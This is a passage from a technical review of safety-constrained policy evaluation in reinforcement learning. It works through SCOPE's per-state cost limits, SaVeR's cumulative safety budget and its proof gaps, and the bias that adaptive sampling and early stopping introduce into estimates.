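The average cost of data collection must not exceed that of running the target policy when ε = 0, and may exceed it by up to 20% when ε = 0.2.

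This problem is hard to solve directly because a single limit on expected cost covers all the states, so how much the behavior policy can incur in one state depends on how much it incurs in the others. The expected cost also contains products of probabilities from different steps, so the problem is generally not convex, unlike the one that SEPEC solves.

SCOPE imposes the limit separately in every state and at every step. From any point in an episode, the behavior policy's expected remaining cost can be at most 1 + ε times the target policy's. This lets the designer work backward from the last step, where each state is a one-step problem. Once those problems are solved, the later costs and variance are known, so each state at the step before also becomes a one-step problem.

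The link between steps is a quantity that Chen and colleagues call the extended reward. It is the expected square of the weighted return from an action onward, before the weight for that action itself. At the last step it is simply *r*². To find it at an earlier step, write *F* for the weighted sum of the later rewards. The estimate is unbiased from the next step on, so *F* averages *q* − *r*. Expanding the square gives

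$$\mathbb E\left[(r+F)^2\right]=r^2+2r(q-r)+\mathbb E[F^2]=2rq-r^2+\mathbb E[F^2]$$

The last term is itself an average of extended rewards one step later. Writing *u* for the extended reward and *p* for the transition probabilities, this gives the recursion

$$u_t(s,a)=2rq_t-r^2+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\sum_{a'}\frac{\pi(a'\mid s')^2}{b(a'\mid s')}\,u_{t+1}(s',a')$$

where *r* and *q*ₜ belong to the state *s* and action *a*. The formula resembles the one for *m*, but *m* assumes that the target takes over after the current step, whereas *u* uses the behavior policy already designed for the later steps.

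Now let *k*ₜ(*s*, *a*) be the expected cost from an action onward, again with the designed policy in control afterward, and let *C*ₜ(*s*) be the target's expected further cost from the state. The problem in each state is

$$\min_b\ \sum_a\frac{\pi(a\mid s)^2}{b(a\mid s)}\,u_t(s,a)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_a b(a\mid s)\,k_t(s,a)\le(1+\varepsilon)\,C_t(s)$$

This is convex, like SEPEC's problem. If every action contributes to the estimate, the solution has the form

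$$b(a\mid s)=\pi(a\mid s)\sqrt{\frac{u_t(s,a)}{\eta+\kappa\,k_t(s,a)}}$$

Here κ is the penalty on each unit of cost, and η makes the probabilities add up to 1. When the limit has no effect, κ is zero and the formula is the square-root rule. When the limit binds, κ rises until the design just meets it, and high-cost actions lose the most probability.

The algorithm follows the same order. It first estimates the target's expected rewards and costs from old data. Then, starting at the last step, it solves the problem in each state and computes the extended rewards and costs for the step before, repeating this until it reaches the first step. The evaluator then runs the finished policy and applies the per-decision estimator to the new episodes.

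### A two-step example

Suppose a target policy first stops or continues, each with probability 1/2. Stopping gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 0, and ends the episode. Continuing gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.4, and leads to a second choice between a mild action and a harsh one. The mild action gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 0, while the harsh action gives a reward of 3 and a cost of 1. The target policy takes each of these actions with probability 1/2.

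An episode's total reward is therefore 1 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time and 4 a quarter of the time. The target's value is 2, its variance is 1.5 and its expected cost is 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.5) = 0.45. Let ε be 0.2.

At the second step, the extended rewards are 1 and 9. Without a limit, the best probabilities would be proportional to 0.5 × 1 and 0.5 × 3, so the behavior policy would take the harsh action 75% of the time. The target's expected cost here is 0.5, so the limit is 0.6 and the harsh action gets a probability of 0.6. The average square of the weighted reward is then

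$$\frac{0.5^2}{0.4}\times1+\frac{0.5^2}{0.6}\times9=4.375$$

At the first step, continuing has an expected return of 3, so its extended reward is 2 × 1 × 3 − 1 + 4.375 = 9.375. Stopping has an extended reward of 1, so the square-root rule would continue about 75% of the time. But continuing has an expected cost of 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, and the limit is 1.2 × 0.45 = 0.54, so SCOPE continues 54% of the time.

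The weighted total is 1.09 if the episode stops (probability 0.46), 2.08 if it continues with the mild action (probability 0.216) and 3.24 if it continues with the harsh one (probability 0.324). Its expected value is exactly 2.

| Design | Continues | Then takes the harsh action | Expected cost | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 50% | 50% | 0.45 | 1.50 |
| SCOPE, ε = 0.2 | 54% | 60% | 0.54 | 0.88 |
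| Alternative within the same limits | 60% | 50% | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| No cost limit | 75% | 75% | 0.86 | 0 |

To reach a standard deviation of 0.1, running the target policy takes 150 episodes and causes 67.5 units of harm. SCOPE takes about 88 episodes and causes about 48 units, so it does less harm in total but more per episode. The design without a limit reaches zero variance, as Hanna and colleagues' ideal case predicts, but only because we gave it every reward in advance.

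The alternative in the third row satisfies SCOPE's limit in both states and has lower variance than SCOPE. It leaves the second choice unchanged and uses the whole allowance on the first. SCOPE can't find this plan because it fixes the second step before the first, and by then the harsh action has used up most of the allowance. Optimizing each step given the steps after it does not guarantee the best overall plan.

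With ε = 0, SCOPE would return the target policy in this example. In both states, the action with larger rewards is the more costly one, so any shift in probability that improves accuracy would exceed the cost limit. If there were two harsh actions with equal costs but different rewards, SCOPE could still shift probability from one to the other.

### Why both guarantees hold

The estimate is unbiased because SCOPE keeps every action that can contribute to it, under the relaxed support condition described earlier. The cost guarantee follows from the limit at the first step, where the expected remaining cost is the expected cost of the whole episode. Averaging this limit over the starting states gives the original limit.

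If costs are never negative, each state's problem has a solution, because the designer can always use the target's own probabilities. If the later steps already satisfy their limits, using these probabilities at the current step makes the immediate cost the same as the target's and the later cost at most 1 + ε times the target's. Since the immediate cost is not negative, the sum is also at most 1 + ε times the target's, which satisfies the limit.

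The SCOPE paper's proofs omit this backward argument. The condition on negative costs matters because, without it, copying the target policy can break the safety limit. Suppose an action reduces damage now, for a cost of −0.9, and leads to an expected cost of 1 later, for a total of 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the limit is 0.12. If the later steps use their full allowance, they cost 1.2 and the total is 0.3, which exceeds the limit even though the current step copies the target. This problem doesn't arise when ε = 0.

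The argument for the variance guarantee has the same structure. If the later steps have no more variance than they would under the target policy, using the target's probabilities at the current step gives no more variance than running the target throughout. SCOPE picks the permitted probabilities that give the lowest variance, so its variance is no higher either. The reduction can be zero, as in the two-step example with ε = 0.

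Together, the guarantees also limit total harm. If each episode incurs at most 1 + ε times the cost of an on-policy episode, and the evaluator needs no more episodes than it would on-policy, then the total cost of reaching a given accuracy is at most 1 + ε times the on-policy total. The mixture designs don't have this property, because they can need many more episodes than on-policy sampling. These results all assume that the designer knows the rewards and costs exactly, but in practice SCOPE learns them from data.

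### When the target is too dangerous to run

SCOPE's limit protects against a behavior policy that is more dangerous than the target policy, but not against danger in the target policy itself. If the target is a cooling policy that would let servers overheat in a tenth of its episodes, SCOPE may let them overheat just as often.

In the two-action example, let the dangerous action have a cost of 1 and the ordinary action a cost of 0. The most accurate policy takes the dangerous action far more often than the target does, so the limit rules it out, and with ε = 0 SCOPE runs the target unchanged. With ε = 0.2, SCOPE takes the dangerous action 1.2% of the time, and the variance falls from 101 to about 84. Neither design would help an operator who considered the target unsafe.

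An absolute safety limit that some policy can meet would protect against such a target, as would a limit set relative to an accepted baseline. But if either limit excludes the target, the argument about variance fails, because it assumes the target is a permitted choice. The variance can then rise well above the variance from sampling with the target, as in the two-action example when the dangerous action becomes rarer. SCOPE can guarantee both safety and accuracy because it only requires sampling to be as safe as the target.

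SCOPE is therefore most useful when running the target policy would be damaging but acceptable. For example, a hospital or factory that has approved a trial of a new policy might want to learn its value with as little damage as possible. If nobody is willing to run the target policy, the evaluator needs a stricter limit and has to accept the extra variance.

### The experiments

Chen and colleagues tested SCOPE on gridworlds with 1,000 and 27,000 states, using 900 runs for each curve. They compared it with running the target policy and with earlier designs that have no cost limit.

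| Measure, relative to running the target | 1,000 states | 27,000 states |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per episode, SCOPE | 0.861 | 0.849 |
| Cost per episode, design without a limit | 1.602 | 1.590 |
| Total cost for equal accuracy, SCOPE | 0.472 | 0.487 |

SCOPE's cost per episode was below the target's, so on average it satisfied even the strictest version of the limit. SCOPE minimizes variance, not cost, but its cost was probably lower because the limit applies to each state separately. SCOPE can use the most accurate choice in states where that choice has a lower cost than the target's, but where it has a higher cost, the limit caps SCOPE's cost, and lower costs in other states don't raise that cap.

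Dividing total cost by cost per episode shows that SCOPE needed about 55% and 57% as many episodes as the target to reach the same accuracy. Its total cost was less than half the target's, mostly because data collection ended sooner. A design with 1.6 times the target's cost per episode would have to reach that accuracy with about 30% of the target's episodes to match SCOPE's total cost, and with fewer than 63% to have a lower total cost than the target.

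In five robot-control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, the total cost of reaching the same accuracy as on-policy evaluation fell by between 25.4% and 57.5%. These tasks are a harder test than the gridworlds because their states are continuous, so the designer can't list every state and solve a separate problem for each.

The published version of *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2025) reports that SCOPE reduces variance more than earlier methods and is also safer. Adding a safety limit can never improve the best achievable variance, but SCOPE can still beat the earlier methods because they don't achieve that best. Liu and Zhang's practical design, for instance, chooses each step as if the target policy would control all the later ones, while SCOPE takes its own later choices into account. Errors in the learned quantities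 also affect each method differently. The result is good evidence that SCOPE works well in these tasks, but it doesn't show that the safety limit leaves the best achievable variance unchanged.

The average costs test the limit only over whole episodes. The behavior policy could have a lower average cost than the target policy and still incur too much cost in some states. All the experiments were simulations, in which a violation damages nothing. An operator with real equipment would want to see the cost in each state, at least where an accident is possible.

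### Work since SCOPE

Later papers have mostly improved accuracy or robustness instead of safety. *Doubly Optimal Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), from the same group, designs the behavior policy together with a prediction of future rewards. The importance weights apply only to the prediction errors, as in the estimator that Kallus and colleagues recommend, so actions with large but predictable rewards need less sampling. This could also help with safety, since dangerous actions with predictable penalties would need fewer samples, but the method has no safety constraint.

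The extended paper by Liu and colleagues gives a condition on the relative error of the designer's estimates under which a chosen fraction of the ideal variance saving in each state remains. It also adds tests on matching problems, in which a system assigns limited resources to requests as they arrive. Here too, the method controls only the variance.

Designers often choose a behavior policy in a simulator and then run it in the real system. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation*, look for a behavior policy that keeps the variance of the evaluation estimates low even if the simulator is wrong. Their algorithm alternates between finding the changes to the environment that increase the variance most and adjusting the policy to reduce the variance under those changes. The designer chooses which changes are plausible.

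Chen, Luo and colleagues tested their design on randomly generated decision problems and on inventory management. In each method's own worst-case environment, variance rose more for the two older designs, by Hanna and colleagues and by Zhong and colleagues, than for simply running the target policy. It rose least for the new design. Designs that aim for accuracy can therefore be fragile, and a cost limit calculated in the same faulty simulator might be too. The same approach could in principle protect against the worst plausible cost, but Chen, Luo and colleagues apply it only to the variance.

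Cost limits do appear in recent work on learning better policies. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) introduces COX-Q, which restricts exploration so that the total cost stays under a threshold both during data collection and after deployment. Methods that learn from other policies' data tend to underestimate costs, and their exploration can lead into risky areas. COX-Q addresses both problems. But a learner can use any data that help it find a better policy, and COX-Q isn't designed to give an unbiased estimate of a fixed target policy's value.

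## Spending a safety budget while costs are still being learned

SCOPE fixes its behavior policy before data collection starts, using costs estimated from old data. With SaVeR, designed by Mukherjee and colleagues, the evaluator knows at the start how safe the baseline is, but has to learn during the run how safe the other actions are and how noisy the rewards are.

### The running budget

SaVeR's cumulative limit comes from work on learning better policies. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a fictional company that wants to try new content on its website but can't afford to be more than 10% below its usual revenue at any point. The company can track a budget, equal to its revenue so far minus 90% of what the old content would have earned, and may experiment as long as the budget stays at or above zero.

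SaVeR applies the same idea to its safety measure, which the paper sometimes calls a cost even though higher values are safer. Write *V*c(*b*) for the expected safety value of an episode under policy *b*, and π₀ for the baseline. After *k* episodes the budget is

$$Z_k=\sum_{j=1}^{k}V_c(b_j)-(1-\alpha)\,k\,V_c(\pi_0)$$

and the limit requires it to be at least zero after every episode. If the baseline has a safety value of 0.5 and α is 0.1, each baseline episode adds 0.05 to the budget. An episode with a safety value of 0 removes 0.45, so nine baseline episodes pay for one of these.

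*Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2019) doesn't allow this kind of saving. It requires every decision to have an expected reward above a threshold, except with a small accepted probability, however cautious the learner's earlier decisions were. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) keeps the cumulative form but applies it to the rewards the learner actually receives. SaVeR's limit applies to expected values, so a run of bad luck can push the actual total below the required level without violating the limit.

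### How SaVeR chooses a policy

SaVeR's estimator extends the separate averages described earlier to sequences, using the known transition probabilities:

$$\hat V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Bigl[\bar R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat V(s')\Bigr]$$

This is called a plug-in estimator. Its error comes from noise in the rewards, not from their size, so in a one-step problem the best sampling probabilities are proportional to π(*a*)σ(*a*), where σ(*a*) is the standard deviation of the reward for action *a*. An action with a large but steady reward needs few samples.

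In a sequence, the formula also counts the noise that comes later:

$$b^*(a\mid s)\propto\pi(a\mid s)\sqrt{\sigma^2(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,M(s')^2}$$

Here *M*(*s*) is the sum of the right-hand side over all actions in state *s*. The evaluator computes it backward from the last step, so an action gets more samples if it leads to states where rewards are noisy.

The noise levels and safety values both have to be estimated, and SaVeR adjusts the two estimates in opposite directions. It adds a margin to each noise estimate, so an action with little data looks noisier and gets more samples. It subtracts a margin from each safety estimate, so the estimated budget is lower than the data alone would suggest. With *S* states, *A* actions, episodes of *L* steps and *n* steps in total, the margin after *T* samples of an action is

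$$L\sqrt{\frac{\log\bigl(SAn(n+1)\bigr)}{T}}$$

Before each of the *K* episodes, the rule checks the estimated budget:

- If it is negative, run the baseline.
- If it is zero or more and this is one of the first √*K* episodes, run an exploration policy that tries the actions widely.
- Otherwise, run the variance-reducing policy.

Exploration can happen only in the first 100 of 10,000 episodes. It is included because variance-reducing sampling concentrates on noisy actions and might leave the safety values of other actions poorly estimated.

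### What the limit makes impossible

Mukherjee and colleagues prove that in some problems no algorithm can both satisfy the limit and stay close to the ideal design. Their example has three actions, a target policy that takes each action a third of the time, and a baseline policy that always takes the first.

| Action | Safety value | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline action | 0.5 | 0.001 |
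| Safer action | 0.5 + α | 0.001 |
| Unsafe action | 0 | 0.25 |

The standard deviations are about 0.032, 0.032 and 0.5. Without a limit, the ideal design samples each action in proportion to its standard deviation, so it takes the unsafe action 89% of the time.

Now let α be 0.1, so that the average safety value must be at least 0.45. The unsafe action can be taken most often if all other decisions use the safer action, which has a safety value of 0.6. If the unsafe action's share is *p*, the limit requires 0.6(1 − *p*) ≥ 0.45, so *p* is at most 25%. The evaluator also needs some samples of the baseline action, which lowers the best share for the unsafe action to about 24%. The variance of the estimate is then 0.117/*n*, which is 3.3 times the ideal design's 0.035/*n*.

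What is impossible here is narrower than "safe evaluation". The estimate still converges to the target's value, and its mean squared error still shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. Without a safety limit, though, an algorithm that has to learn the noise levels can get its excess error over the ideal design to shrink at the faster rate of *n*^(−3/2), so in a long run it does almost as well as the ideal. With the limit, the excess is at least 0.082/*n*. The safe design therefore has 3.3 times the ideal error after a thousand decisions and after a billion. (The printed proof uses α = 0.25 and treats the listed variances as standard deviations, which changes the numbers but not the conclusion.)

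To reach a standard deviation of 0.01, the ideal design needs about 350 decisions and takes the unsafe action about 313 times, while the best safe design needs about 1,170 decisions and takes it about 285 times. As with the average limits discussed earlier, the budget mostly spreads the unsafe actions over a longer run.

SaVeR does worse than the best safe design in this example because it rebuilds the budget only by running the baseline, which adds 0.05 each time. Taking the safer action would add 0.15. The table assumes that the noise levels and safety values are known. "Safe on-policy" means running the target whenever the budget allows and the baseline otherwise.

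| Design | Share of unsafe action | Variance × *n* |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal, no limit | 89% | 0.035 |
| Best design within the limit | 24% | 0.117 |
| Safe on-policy | 12.5% | 0.223 |
| SaVeR's rule | 10% | 0.292 |

Even safe on-policy sampling is more accurate here, because the target policy takes the safer action a third of the time and so offsets more of its own risk. SaVeR's advantage depends on the target rarely choosing the noisy actions, as in the simulations below.

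### The tractability condition

To exclude such cases, Mukherjee and colleagues assume that the problem is tractable. Let *D* be the fraction of the baseline's safety value that the least safe policy would lose, and let *C* be a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how much of the sampling the noisiest actions need. The printed condition is

$$\sqrt n\ \ge\ \frac{D/\alpha}{C\,D/\alpha-1},\qquad\text{with}\quad \frac{C\,D}{\alpha}>1$$

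This condition does not exclude the three-action example. The unsafe action loses all of the baseline's safety value, so *D* = 1, and *C* is about 0.89. With α = 0.1, the right-hand side is 10/7.9, or about 1.3, so any run of two or more decisions meets the condition. It also gets easier to meet as α shrinks, even though a smaller α means a stricter limit.

The mistake is in the last steps of the derivation, which divide by a negative number without reversing the inequality. The starting point is sound. If the unsafe policy needs a share *C* of a long run and each use loses a fraction *D* of the baseline's safety value, the average loss is *CD*, and the limit allows at most α. The condition should therefore be

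$$C\,D\le\alpha$$

In the example, this check requires 0.89 to be at most 0.1, so it correctly fails. The corrected version is somewhat cautious because it assumes that only the baseline offsets unsafe episodes.

### Bounds on the error

Under the tractability assumption and a uniform target, the paper gives a lower bound on the excess error of any safe algorithm. The comparison is with a "safe oracle", which follows SaVeR's switching rule but knows the noise levels in advance. For one-step problems, the excess is at least a constant times

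$$\frac{\max\bigl\{A^{1/3},\ H^2A^{2/3}\bigr\}}{n^{3/2}},\qquad H=1+\frac{\Delta}{\alpha\,V_c(\pi_0)}$$

where Δ is the gap in safety value between the oracle's sampling and the baseline. In sequences, √(*SAL*²) replaces *A*^(1/3) and *SAL*² replaces *A*^(2/3). If the gap is 0.1 and the baseline's safety value is 0.5, then *H* is 3 for α = 0.1 and 5 for α = 0.05. Halving the permitted loss nearly triples *H*².

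The upper bound on SaVeR's mean squared error has three parts. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

$$\frac{M(s_1)^2}{n}+\frac{M(s_1)^2}{n}\bigl(M\,L\,S\,A^2+H_2\bigr)^2+\text{terms that shrink as }n^{-3/2}$$

The first part is the error of the ideal design without a limit, starting from the initial state *s*₁. The second comes from running episodes with the baseline, and the last from having to learn the noise levels. *M* is the sum of *M*(*s*) over all states. *H*₂ measures how much the limit interferes with sampling and grows in proportion to 1/α.

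The first two parts both shrink as 1/*n*, but the second can be far larger. The paper's tree-shaped test problem has 15 states, 2 actions and 4 steps, so *LSA*² is 240, and *M* is at least 4.8. The second part is then more than a million times the first. The theorem establishes the rate, but an evaluator can't use it to decide how many episodes to run.

Mukherjee and colleagues say on their conference poster that SaVeR's excess error matches the rate achieved without a limit. However, their supporting result compares SaVeR with an upper bound on the safe oracle's error, not with the error itself, and that bound contains the same enormous term. In an appendix to the paper, they acknowledge that the upper and lower bounds are therefore not directly comparable, and they leave the match as a conjecture.

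### What the violation bound counts

The paper's abstract says that SaVeR satisfies the safety constraint, and Mukherjee and colleagues list this among their main results. The theorem in question bounds the number of "predicted violations", meaning episodes after which the estimated budget is negative. Its leading term is

$$\frac{H_2}{2}\cdot\frac{n}{M_{\min}}$$

where *M*min is the smallest *M*(*s*) of any state. This grows in proportion to the length of the run. In the three-action example with α = 0.1, *H*₂ is about 1.67 and *M*min about 0.19, so the bound is roughly 4.4*n*, several times the total number of decisions.

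SaVeR runs the baseline when its budget estimate is negative, so the proof counts baseline episodes. Because the estimate includes a safety margin, the true budget may still be positive when SaVeR predicts a violation. A large count therefore doesn't show that SaVeR is dangerous, but the bound also doesn't show that the limit holds after every episode.

A more specific reason to doubt that it does is that SaVeR checks the budget left by past episodes but not how the next episode might change it. Suppose the evaluator knows all the safety values in the three-action example and takes the unsafe action whenever the rule permits. The budget starts at zero, so the evaluator takes the unsafe action first, which lowers the budget to −0.45. Nine baseline decisions bring it back to zero, and the rule permits the unsafe action again. The budget is therefore below zero after nine of every ten decisions.

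Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, avoids this. Before trying a new action, it computes a lower bound on what the budget would be afterward, and takes the default action if that bound is negative. In the example, it would take the default action nine times before taking the unsafe action, so the budget would never fall below zero. The long-run share of unsafe actions would still be 10%. SaVeR could use the same check and lose almost no accuracy.

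In the simulations in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020), algorithms that had to keep the true budget positive at every step never broke the limit. An ordinary learning algorithm with no budget did break it, mostly near the start, when it was exploring heavily.

SaVeR's safety margin gives some protection in practice. With three actions and 1,000 decisions, the margin is about 3.9 after one sample of an action, far more than the highest safety value of 0.6, and it is still 0.39 after 100 samples. Many baseline episodes will therefore usually follow an early risky one. But the margin can't prevent the first risky episode, because the estimated budget is zero before any data arrive, and the rule allows exploration at zero.

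How much the shortfall matters depends on the harm. In the example with known safety values, it never exceeds 0.45, while the limit requires a total of 450 after 1,000 decisions. That difference is small enough for a company that measures safety in revenue to ignore, but not for an operator who adopted a cumulative limit to prevent an early accident.

### Accuracy without a promise of unbiasedness

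SaVeR aims for a low mean squared error, and Mukherjee and colleagues don't claim that its estimate is unbiased. Separate averages for each action are unbiased when the evaluator fixes the number of samples of each action in advance. In SaVeR those numbers depend on noise and safety estimates calculated from earlier results, which can bias the averages.

Importance weighting can't correct this, because SaVeR doesn't choose actions at random. In each state, the variance-reducing policy takes the action with the highest ratio of desired share to number of samples so far. If two actions should each get half the samples and have 6 and 4, it takes the second. This keeps the sample close to the desired proportions and prevents an unlucky draw from producing too many unsafe actions. But given the data so far, the chosen action has probability 1 and all others have probability 0, so the support condition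 fails at every decision where the target policy might take another action. In the three-action example, every importance weight would be 1/3, when the weights should average 1.

The method also requires evaluators to know the transition probabilities and the baseline's safety value, which they often don't, and the baseline must be deterministic. The theory covers only tree-shaped problems, in which just one path leads to each state. When several paths lead to the same state, the ideal proportions depend on one another circularly and have no closed-form solution. SaVeR then ignores the overlap and uses the tree formula as an approximation.

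### The simulations

Mukherjee and colleagues compared SaVeR with the safe oracle and safe on-policy sampling in four settings, and with SEPEC in the two one-step ones.

The first was an 11-action bandit in which each action's safety value equaled its average reward. The baseline action had an average reward of 0.5 and the best action 0.9, both with a variance of 0.0001. The other nine actions were noisy, with average rewards between 0.02 and 0.03 and a variance of 40. The target policy took each of the two good actions 40% of the time and divided the remaining 20% among the noisy ones. Without a safety limit, an ideal design would take the noisy actions more than 99% of the time, so there was a lot to gain from sampling them more often.

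SaVeR had a lower error than both SEPEC and safe on-policy sampling, which left much of their safety budgets unused. The target in this test is safer than the baseline, with an average safety value of about 0.565, so safe on-policy sampling almost never needs to fall back on the baseline. The test shows that SaVeR can use spare safety budget to improve accuracy, but it provides less evidence about how SaVeR performs when the target is too dangerous to run.

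The second setting used film ratings from the MovieLens 1M dataset, with 30 films as actions and 8,000 rounds. SaVeR again had the lowest error of the three practical methods. The paper attributes SEPEC's slower progress to its use of importance weighting. SEPEC also assumes the same maximum noise for every action, so it doesn't favor the noisy ones. However, its estimate is unbiased.

The experiment on sequential decisions used a tree with 15 states and α = 0.25. In each state, the target policy took a low-variance action (0.01) with probability 0.95 and a high-variance action (20) with probability 0.05. At the last step, the ideal design would take the high-variance action about 70% of the time. SaVeR's error eventually matched the safe oracle's.

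The last test was a 4 × 4 gridworld, also with α = 0.25, where the target policy moved right or down with probability 0.45 each and left or up with probability 0.05 each. Several paths lead to each square, so the theory doesn't apply, but SaVeR still matched the oracle and had a lower error than safe on-policy sampling. The paper describes the left and up moves as noisy but lists a variance of 0.01 for all four moves, which is probably a misprint.

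The tests on sequences make one part of the problem easier than it would be in practice. When the budget was negative, the learner could get the baseline's exact value without running an episode. A real operator would have to run the baseline, which would take time and carry whatever risk the baseline has.

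## Bias from sampling that reacts to results and from safety stops

SaVeR uses earlier results to decide how often to take each action, and that alone can bias a simple average. Suppose an action succeeds half the time, and a cautious operator tries it once, then again only if the first trial succeeds.

| Results | Probability | Observed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, no second trial | 1/2 | 0 |
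| Success, then failure | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| Success, then success | 1/4 | 1 |

The expected success rate is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.375, although the true rate is 0.5. It is too low because the operator collects no more data to correct an unlucky first trial, while a second trial tends to pull the average back down after a lucky one.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give the exact size of the bias:

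$$\text{bias}=-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\text{average},\ \text{number of trials})}{\mathbb E[\text{number of trials}]}$$

The covariance is positive here because good results lead to more trials. It equals 0.1875, and the expected number of trials is 1.5, so the bias is −0.1875/1.5 = −0.125.

The expected number of successes is 0.75, exactly the true rate times the expected number of trials. So if a company follows the same rule at a thousand sites, dividing all the successes by all the trials gives about 0.5, the true rate, while averaging the sites' success rates gives about 0.375.

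### When reacting to results makes options look worse

*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2018) proves that, at any round fixed in advance, the expected value of each option's sample average is at or below its true mean if the sampling rule meets two conditions. First, whenever the rule picks an option, it would also have picked it if that option's average so far had been higher and everything else the same. Second, when the rule passes over an option, that option's results don't affect which of the others it picks. With only two options, the first condition is enough. The expected average equals the true mean only if an option's own results have no effect on how often the rule picks it.

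The theorem covers the greedy rule, which always takes the option with the best average so far, and a version of it that sometimes picks at random. It also covers Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the current probability that it is the best one. Under these rules, even the best option's average has a negative bias. But Shin and colleagues prove that choosing the option with the highest average at the end introduces a positive bias, so that option may still look better than it is.

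In Nie and colleagues' experiments, the options had average rewards between 0.25 and 1, with a noise variance of 1. After 8 to 40 samples, the sample averages were too low by 0.25 to 0.37, at least as large as the gap between the two best options. Under the greedy rule, a bias of about −0.2 remained after 1,000 samples because the rule never returned to options that had started badly. When the rule sometimes picked at random, the bias almost disappeared in long runs.

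A safety rule that avoids options with poor records can have the same effect. If an option causes harm in half its trials and the operator repeats it only after a harmless first trial, the expected observed harm rate is 62.5%. An evaluator who estimates the target policy's value from such averages will underestimate it and may reject a policy that is safe enough. The direction of the bias is less clear for SaVeR because its sampling also responds to noise.

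Nie and colleagues tested two corrections. The first takes two samples whenever the rule picks an option, using one to guide later choices and keeping the other for the estimate. The average of the kept samples is unbiased, but with the same total number of samples, its mean squared error was 1% to 35% higher than the simple average's. It also means trying a dangerous option twice each time the rule picks it. The second correction models how the sampling rule made its choices. It removed between 82% and 98% of the bias, but the evaluator must know the rule and add random noise to the rule's choices during data collection.

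### Stopping at the first harm

Many operators would stop a trial as soon as something goes wrong. Suppose the true harm rate is 10% and the operator allows at most two trials, stopping after the first harm. With probability 0.1, harm occurs on the first trial and the observed rate is 100%. With probability 0.09, it occurs on the second and the observed rate is 50%. Otherwise the observed rate is zero. The average observed rate is

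$$0.1\times1+0.09\times0.5=0.145$$

or 14.5%. If the operator keeps going until the first harm, however long it takes, a formula in Shin and colleagues' paper gives an average of 25.6%. They prove more generally that the average is too high if higher results make the run end sooner. Here a "high" result is harm, so the error is on the cautious side. But a company that ends a trial once profits look good enough will overestimate its profits.

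An unbiased estimator does exist. Let it return *u* if the first trial causes harm, *v* if only the second does, and *w* if neither does. For a true harm rate *p*, it must satisfy

$$p\,u+(1-p)p\,v+(1-p)^2w=p$$

for every possible *p*. Setting *p* = 0 gives *w* = 0. Dividing what remains by *p* gives *u* + (1 − *p*)*v* = 1, which holds for every *p* only if *u* = 1 and *v* = 0. The only unbiased estimator is therefore the result of the first trial, and it ignores the second.

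The same algebra gives the same answer for any maximum number of trials, so the unbiased estimate of the harm rate is zero even after 99 harmless trials and then one harmful one. In the two-trial case, the unbiased estimator is slightly more accurate than the observed rate, with a mean squared error of 0.090 against 0.104. But few people would accept an estimate that ignores 99 of 100 trials.

### Importance weighting when probabilities depend on history

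The proof that importance weighting is unbiased assumed that earlier results don't affect data collection. It can be extended. Let *H*ₜ₋₁ be everything on record before round *t*, and let *b*ₜ be the behavior policy that the designer chooses from that record. The weighted reward is

$$G_t=\frac{\pi(A_t\mid X_t)}{b_t(A_t\mid X_t)}\,R_t$$

Given the history, *b*ₜ is an ordinary policy with known probabilities, so the one-step proof applies and the expected value of *G*ₜ is *V*(π). This holds after every possible history, so it also holds on average over histories:

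$$\mathbb E\left[\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^N G_t\right]=\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^N\mathbb E\bigl[\,\mathbb E[G_t\mid H_{t-1}]\,\bigr]=V(\pi)$$

The weighted rewards may be correlated, but the expected value of a sum doesn't depend on that.

*b*ₜ must satisfy the support condition after every possible history. The designer must set its probabilities before the action, without information about the reward to come, and must record them. The number of rounds *N* must not depend on the results, and the contexts and rewards must keep the same distribution throughout. For sequences, these conditions apply to episodes instead of rounds.

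*Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) proves the result for bandits without contexts and explains why the fixed *N* matters. Importance weighting divides by *N*, the number of rounds, while a simple average divides by the number of times the option was chosen, which depends on the results.

Suppose the cautious operator tries the 50% option once, then in a second round tries it with probability 0.9 after a success and 0.1 after a failure. The simple average has an expected value of 0.40. With importance weighting, the second round contributes 0.5 on average whether the first succeeded or failed, so the expected estimate is 0.5.

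Importance weighting again increases variance. If the option fails, is selected again anyway and then succeeds, the success has a weight of 10 and the estimated success rate is (0 + 10)/2 = 5, or 500%. The weighted estimate has a mean squared error of 0.69, compared with 0.19 for the simple average. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, importance weighting had 2.4 to 4 times the mean squared error of simple averages.

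Who enters an experiment can also depend on earlier results. In *Budgeted Active Experimentation for Treatment Effect Estimation from Observational and Randomized Data* (2026), an algorithm picks the most informative people, and a random draw then decides which of them get the treatment, such as a coupon. Each draw gives an unbiased estimate of the effect on a person like the one chosen. But the average over the people chosen isn't the average over the whole population, so the method uses a model to extend the results to that population.

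### Dropping an action or ending the run

If the operator never repeats the option after a failure, the option's probability in the second round is zero. The one-step proof then fails for that history, because the second round contributes 0 instead of 0.5. The expected estimate is 0.375, the same as the simple average.

In a bandit without contexts, the bias from dropping actions is

$$-\sum_a\pi(a)\,r(a)\times(\text{expected share of rounds in which } a \text{ has probability zero})$$

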